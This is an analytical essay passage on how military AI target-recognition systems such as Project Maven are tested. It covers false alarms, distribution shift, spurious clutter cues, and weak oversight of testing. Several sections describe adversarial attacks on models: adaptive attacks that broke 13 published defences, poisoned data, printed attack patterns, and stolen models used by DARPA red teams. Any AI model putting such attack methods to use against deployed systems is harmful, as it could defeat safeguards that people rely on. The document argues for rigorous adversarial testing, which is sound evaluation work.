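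False alarms matter at least as much. *Point, click, destroy* reports that, long after it arrived in Ukraine, Maven still made ten false detections for every square kilometre it assessed. Before Operation Anaconda, the Americans searched an area of ten kilometres by ten. Maven would make 1,000 false detections over an area that size. If the area held 50 real vehicles and Maven found 60% of them, only 30 of its 1,030 detections would be right, or about 3%. An analyst could still find this useful, since checking 1,030 marked spots is much quicker than searching the whole area, but a weapon that attacked every marked spot would make 1,000 mistaken strikes.

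### What newer evidence there is

These figures describe Maven as of 2024. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, and Maven has more data. Its use has also grown, to more than 100,000 personnel by September 2026 (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). But no accuracy figures for 2025 or 2026 seem to be public, and Air Force Times was still using the 2024 numbers in spring 2026. Kraus notes that the program's budget is classified and that the project has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years.

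*Building the Tech Coalition*, a case study of the 18th Airborne Corps by Georgetown University's CSET, measures Maven by firing efficiency and the reduction in soldiers needed, rather than by accuracy. But an efficient headquarters can process wrong targets just as quickly.

Manson reports that the Maven team began a big effort in 2023 to collect pictures of Chinese vessels, and has since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that recognises a Chinese destroyer. But accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to be", Manson says, and a drop of spray on the lens of a boat with one camera can interrupt tracking. In peacetime China decides which ships to show and how they look, so it has some control over the training data.

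The most direct recent figure from combat comes from Ihor Matviyuk, director of Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones. He told Air Force Times that automatic targeting gets less than half of the targets "because they are all still camouflaged". He gave no count, but he sells such drones and so has little reason to understate their performance. He thinks automatic targeting works well in massive offensives, when targets are in the open. This matches what Biddle found about American sensors in Afghanistan in 2001.

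Civilian research suggests that new surroundings now reduce a model's performance much less than they reduced Maven's. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained three classifiers on one collection of aerial pictures and tested them on two others. Accuracy fell from about 98% to between 84% and 93%, and the newest type of network lost the least. But the models classified whole scenes, such as beaches, that nobody was trying to disguise.

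They also tested software meant to flag unfamiliar pictures, which an abstaining model needs. Methods that judged one picture at a time did poorly. In the main comparison, when the threshold was set so that they correctly identified 95% of either the familiar or the unfamiliar pictures, they misidentified 83 to 88% of the other kind. Methods that compared batches of 16 to 64 pictures with the training data did much better, and some reliably detected the change even with 16. A drone's software might therefore detect fairly soon that the drone is over unfamiliar territory, but still be unable to identify which of its own answers are unreliable.

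### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can also score well in a test by learning something other than the target. The story of a tank detector that learned the weather is probably a legend, but a case in radar is documented. In the 1990s the Pentagon collected radar images of military vehicles for a public dataset called MSTAR, which researchers still use to compare recognition programs. In the standard test, programs train on images of ten types of vehicle taken with the radar pointed down at 17 degrees, then are tested on images taken at 15 degrees. Many score above 99%.

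The collectors imaged each type of vehicle in much the same surroundings for both the training and test images, so the radar echoes from the soil and grass, known as clutter, differ from one type to another. A program can learn to associate a certain texture of grass with a certain tank. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that various networks relied on clutter to different degrees.

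They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out credit among the members of a team. With only two regions in an image, the clutter's share of the credit is

½ [(score with clutter alone − score with neither) + (score with both − score with target alone)]

Suppose a program that sorts targets into ten types scores 10%, the rate expected from guessing, when given neither the target nor the clutter around it. It scores 40% with the clutter alone, 85% with the target alone and 99% with both. Adding the clutter raises the score by 30 points without the target and by 14 points with it, so the clutter's share is the average, 22 points. The target's share, calculated the same way, is 67 points, and the two shares add up to the whole rise from 10% to 99%. On a battlefield with different grass, the program could lose most of the clutter's 22 points, or do worse if the new grass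 resembles the grass around a different type of tank in the training images.

Engineers can check for this by blanking out the vehicles and seeing whether the program still does better than guessing. They can also paste vehicles onto new backgrounds or, best of all, collect test images somewhere else. MSTAR's two-degree change of angle is a much easier test than the change in the Air Force experiment.

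Choosing among many models can inflate a score too. *Point, click, destroy* reports that the Maven team cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. Suppose 1,500 models each have a true accuracy of 50%, and each is tested on 100 pictures. The best two dozen will average about 62% by luck alone, and will drop back to 50% on new pictures. Avoiding this inflation requires scoring the chosen models on a second test set that played no part in the selection, and the team may well have done so.

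The choice of test cases also limits what a test can show. In one incident, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it found the man in less than a second. This is good evidence that the software can be faster than a tired person. But the team picked the video because there was a shepherd in it, so the test can't measure how often Maven would report a shepherd who wasn't there.

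### Tests in which the enemy can win

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a test at an Army base in North Carolina in the summer of 2020. A program scanned satellite pictures and suggested a target, soldiers confirmed it, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The target was a decommissioned tank on a range, with no crew to move or hide it. This was a sensible first test of whether the parts worked together, but it didn't test whether the program could find a tank that an enemy was moving or hiding.

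Adding disguises to a test helps, but the result depends on who chooses the disguises. Suppose a detector finds 90% of bare tanks, 80% of tanks under nets and 20% of tanks under cut branches. In a test with equal numbers of each, it finds 63%. Once crews notice which tanks survive, they will all use branches, and the detector will find 20%. To predict its performance in war, the testers need an opposing team that can see results, change its methods and try again.

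The US military tried this in Millennium Challenge 2002, a war game that lasted three weeks, involved about 13,500 people and cost some $250 million. US Joint Forces Command ran it to test ideas including effects-based operations, the method Mattis later rejected. Before the game began, the command's head, General William Kernan, said the opposing force would be free to win. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led that force, which represented a country on the Persian Gulf.

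The American side, Blue, knocked out Van Riper's main communications and expected him to switch to satellite and mobile phones, which it could monitor. Instead, he sent orders by motorcycle courier and launched aircraft using light signals rather than radio. When Blue's fleet approached, he struck first with enough cruise missiles to overwhelm its defences, then attacked with small boats. By the usual count, he sank 16 ships, including an aircraft carrier. He used methods that were already old in 1945, and beat Blue's sensors mainly by denying them data.

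The controllers then refloated the ships and restarted the game with tighter rules, and Blue won. According to Van Riper, they made his side switch on air-defence radars where Blue could destroy them and forbade it to shoot at aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. He gave up command when he found that his staff were getting instructions that contradicted his own.

Officials denied rigging the result. General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that leaving Blue out of action after the first day would have wasted the other 13 days of experiments. That is a fair defence of the restart, because thousands of real troops were waiting to practise landings and nobody could learn to supply a force that had been sunk. It is a much weaker defence of the new rules, because the controllers could have restored the fleet and let Van Riper attack it again. The command later admitted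 in its own report that it had constrained the opposing force "to the point where the end state was scripted".

A scripted exercise can still train people, but Blue's victory after the restart was no evidence that its methods would work against an opponent like Van Riper. The first days of the exercise suggested that they would fail, though one simulated battle can't show how often he would have succeeded.

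### Teams that attack models

Researchers who defend models against deliberate attack have had a similar problem. A team invents a defence, tests it against attacks designed for undefended models, and reports success. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got around all 13 published defences they examined by designing an attack for each. Many of the original teams had tried to test against an opponent who adapts, but they had not worked hard enough at breaking their own defences.

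DARPA began a program called GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) in 2019, partly to reduce mistakes in such tests. It paid for theory, new defences and shared tools. One tool, Armory, runs the same attacks against different defences under the same conditions, so that teams can compare results. Another, APRICOT, is a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed attack patterns placed in public scenes, where light and distance weaken them. In 2024 DARPA was passing the tools on to the Pentagon's AI office.

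A fixed collection of attacks goes out of date, however, just as KataGo's training on known ring positions did. SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a later DARPA program, aims instead to build a standing team of attackers to test ground vehicles and drones that the military expects to field within a few years. The team is supposed to combine poisoned data, physical patterns and stolen models with jamming and hacking, and to try them on whole systems in exercises, which is much closer to what an enemy would do. DARPA does not seem to have published any failure rates from SABER, so outsiders can't yet use it to judge a particular weapon.

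### A good rule and fewer people to apply it

On paper, American policy already requires such tests. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems* (Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023) requires testing to give sufficient confidence that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". It also requires a new review if the expected countermeasures change substantially. If applied strictly, the directive would rule out a test against an abandoned tank, and it could require a new review every few weeks in a war like Ukraine's.

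The rule's effect is hard to judge. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the senior review that an earlier version required, and officials can waive most of that review when the military need is urgent. The directive also may not cover Maven, because it governs weapons and Maven recommends targets for people to approve. However, General Chris Donahue, who expanded Maven's use in Ukraine, agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system.

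The rule may soon change. In a June 2026 memorandum on adopting AI faster, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A Senate committee has approved text that would put the requirement about adaptive adversaries into law and set up a repository of system failures. The job would go to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

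That office is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, or DOT&E, which Congress created in 1983 after scandals over badly tested weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He argued that some of its work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader*.

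GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the staff with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programs. A letter to Hegseth from members of Congress, released by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), cites the auditors' figures that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and the number of programs it oversaw fell from 265 to 173. For about two months, staff also lost access to the central store of test data, which a contractor had managed.

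Hegseth's point about speed is reasonable, since a test that takes a year is little use for a radio that works for three months. But adaptive testing takes more skilled people per system than a fixed test, because someone has to play the enemy. Ways of assessing AI-enabled systems are also "still emerging", according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*. The Institute for Law & AI notes that Congress has ordered the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses.

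Outsiders can see less of the test results than before. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has no entry for Maven among its department-wide or Army programs, and by the end of July 2026 the office had taken all its public annual reports offline. In Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), a defence official said that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. This worry is legitimate, because an enemy who reads that a detector misses tanks beside barns will park its tanks there. But some of the removed reports had been public for years, and any serious adversary has presumably copied them.

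### What a robustness claim must state

A percentage score from a test predicts little about war unless the test conditions are known. Anyone claiming that a system is robust has to state what the opponent in the test knew and could do, including whether the opposing team had a copy of the software, as the attackers of the Go programs did, or could only watch which vehicles got hit. They should also state how many attempts the team had and what materials it could use. A detector that withstands an afternoon of attack by strangers may still fail during a month of attack by people who have captured it.

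The claim must name the sensors, their angle and distance, the terrain, the weather, and an expiry date. Excalibur kept its accuracy for about a year and then lost most of it within months, so a score without a date is nearly useless against an enemy who is trying to defeat the system. An alarm could end the claim before its expiry date, for example if a batch test shows that the pictures have changed.

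The abstention rate matters because a model can raise its accuracy by answering less often. Suppose one model labels all 100 pictures in a test and gets 60 right. Another labels only 40, gets 38 right and passes the other 60 to analysts. The second model is 95% accurate on the pictures it labels. It is far better than the first if the analysts have time for the other 60, and perhaps worse if they don't. The claim should also give the number of false alarms, preferably per square kilometre.

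Finally, the claim must include how the testers knew the right answers. They can know on a range because they parked the tanks themselves, but in combat they may have only another analyst's opinion. Even experts may struggle to judge whether a plan recommended by AI is right. In a 2025 Air Force trial, software produced attack plans faster than people but made subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather (Breaking Defense, 2025).

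A model's output must also answer the question that the decision depends on. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and American helicopters attacked it. They killed two men and maimed a third, who said that they were farm workers driving home (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*). The US military rejected his claim. A test of vehicle detection would count this detection as a success regardless of who was in the vehicle. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, but any comparison is inexact because information about which strikes Maven aided remains classified.

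A usable claim might read as follows (the figures are invented): "From drones with daylight and thermal cameras, 1 to 3 km away, in snow or bare woodland, the detector finds at least 75% of tanks, with at most one false alarm per square kilometre. It passes up to 20% of pictures to analysts. The opposing crews had nets, heaters and two weeks to learn from our strikes, but no copy of the software. Testers recorded the position of every vehicle. This claim is valid until 1 March." The number of vehicles tested also matters. If the detector finds 42 of 50 tanks, it scores 84%, but chance alone could shift that by about ten points either way. A thousand pictures of the same ten tanks count as a sample of ten.

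The published figures for the Air Force experiment and for Maven leave most of this out:

| | Air Force experiment (2021) | Maven figures (published 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | None mentioned | None described |
| Sensors and conditions | Two sensors, with rough angles | Several kinds of imagery; separate figure for snow |
| Period of validity | Not given | Not given |
| Abstention rate | Not given; program reported 90% confidence | Not given |
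| Ground truth | Not explained | Not explained |

The Air Force result is still good evidence that a model can fail badly when the view changes while reporting high confidence. The Maven figures indicate that soldiers beat the software in at least one test and that the software did much worse in snow. An army can't take a planning figure from either result, because neither shows what happens when the tank crews respond.

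The Pentagon may have fuller figures that it can't safely publish. It could still publish the test date, the sensors used, and how much time the opposing team had, without revealing which disguise worked. If there are enough testers who don't answer to the program's managers, they could review the rest.
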